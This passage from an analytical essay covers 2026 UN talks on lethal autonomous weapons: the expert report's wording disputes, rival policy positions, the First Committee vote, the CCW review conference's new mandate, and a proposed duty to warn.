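The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report is weaker in part than the December draft, which included a duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed that paragraph the day before adoption. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group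 of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he did so because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work.

The definition leaves out a weapon sent against a group of targets that a person has chosen, and the experts argued about this too. Ireland objected that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon travels, as in the earlier example of drones that arrive after a tank formation has scattered. Bangladesh wanted the text to say "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have chosen each one. It argued that this would reduce the risk of unintended engagements (United Nations transcript of the same session). The chair kept "specific group of targets" but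 put on record that it means a grouping the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon picks its own targets.

A's vessels fall within the definition because "any craft that matches the profile of an attacker" is a category. A swarm aimed at B's squadron as a named formation might fall outside the definition, although the swarm could just as easily hit the wrong ship after the squadron had moved.

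Governments also put their own interpretations of the report on record. Turkey said that nothing in it requires states to share source code or training data, which rules out the most direct way of checking software. It also said that the paragraph on human control over a weapon's mission still allows autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". A state could likewise claim that a vessel was using an authorised self-protection function when it fired because its software classified a frigate as attacking it.

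### Three positions on what to do

Shugart and others who prefer rules of conduct expect armed forces to field autonomous weapons whatever diplomats agree. There is good evidence for this, since the countries most likely to meet each other's uncrewed vessels are spending heavily on them. But the expectation can be self-fulfilling, because a government that assumes its rival will deploy such weapons has a reason to deploy its own. Two rivals can adopt rules of conduct without waiting for 128 states to agree, apply them to vessels already at sea, and watch whether the other side keeps them. The rules leave the fleets in place, though, so the victim of a mistake may still be afraid to wait before responding.

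Supporters of putting binding limits first think that delay makes agreement harder, because armed forces come to depend on weapons they already have. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, urged states that month to support talks on a new protocol. Most arguments on this side are humanitarian, but Bangladesh made one based on security. It told the other experts that states limit weapons when doing so "serves their security better than retaining them", and that states should negotiate before technology overtakes what they have agreed.

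The main objection to this position is that a treaty needs the countries that own the weapons to join. If A and B stay out, a ban among everyone else has no effect in the strait. Supporters of the position can answer that most of the people they want to protect live elsewhere, and that a widely accepted rule may make even non-members more cautious. That answer is reasonable for civilian protection but weaker for unintentional war, where a few rival navies matter far more than the rest of the world.

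At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He added that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Austria replied in effect that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

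Russia is right that no treaty is needed for humanitarian law to apply, and the experts' draft includes the same point. But humanitarian law governs how armed forces fight once a conflict exists. B's government would face a separate question, which is whether a state may respond with force to a machine's mistake. Lawyers disagree on the answer.

Governments can agree on both rules of conduct and limits on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement and their first limits on strategic missiles on consecutive days in May 1972. Some campaigners may fear that agreeing how autonomous weapons should behave would make them seem acceptable. That is a real drawback if a ban is within reach, but a small one if the countries concerned have already refused it.

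### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution calling for negotiations. The vote was 163 to five, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The other 25 UN members abstained or did not vote. China did not vote against the resolution, but it has not promised to accept binding limits.

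Such resolutions are not binding, and a large majority cannot make up for the absence of the main military powers. The vote still helps show where the disagreement lies. Support for negotiations is close to universal, but three of the five opponents (the United States, Russia and Israel) are among the countries most active in developing these weapons.

The key decision, whether to begin formal negotiations on a treaty to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons, was due at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a Khaama Press report based on Reuters.

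The talks ran through the night and ended on the morning of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Citing the Guardian, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Russia had drawn out the talks to prevent stricter limits, and that the United States did not support binding rules. It lists Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones, among the countries that favoured or would accept a protocol. Much of what outsiders know about the obstruction comes from campaigners and unnamed delegates. In September, Russia had promised to work constructively on a new mandate, but only for a forum that would continue discussions.

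The dispute was partly over one word. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). English-language reports also give the word as "elaborate". Thöni said the next two years should clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, a division that follows the two-tier approach.

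Under the new mandate, the experts will develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes somewhat further than the previous mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). But the experts still decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation that the instrument be binding.

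Reactions to the mandate reflected existing positions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity (Anews). Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed to go on talking "for the 14th year", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

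### Leaving the consensus behind

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to satisfy them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Russia, which would have no veto in another forum, has said that moving the talks on autonomous weapons to one would be counterproductive.

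Several European states have also withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined. ThePrint mentioned these withdrawals in March 2026 as part of the difficult setting for the Geneva talks. In the same report, In den Bosch said that Guterres would realistically miss his target of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in 2026. A treaty without the major powers might protect civilians in many conflicts and build a norm over time. It would offer little to two navies facing each other in a strait, and a member whose neighbour was buying armed swarms might leave.

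The CCW's two-year mandate at least keeps the major powers in the talks. If the experts want their instrument to reduce the risk of unintentional war as well as protect civilians, the easiest addition would be a duty to warn, as in 1907. A state that lost control of an autonomous weapon, or learned that one had fired by mistake, would have to tell the countries in danger at once. The draft already asks states to be able to deactivate these weapons and to investigate what went wrong, so they would have most of the information. States that reject limits would have less reason to object, because a duty to warn would not stop them from building or using any weapon.
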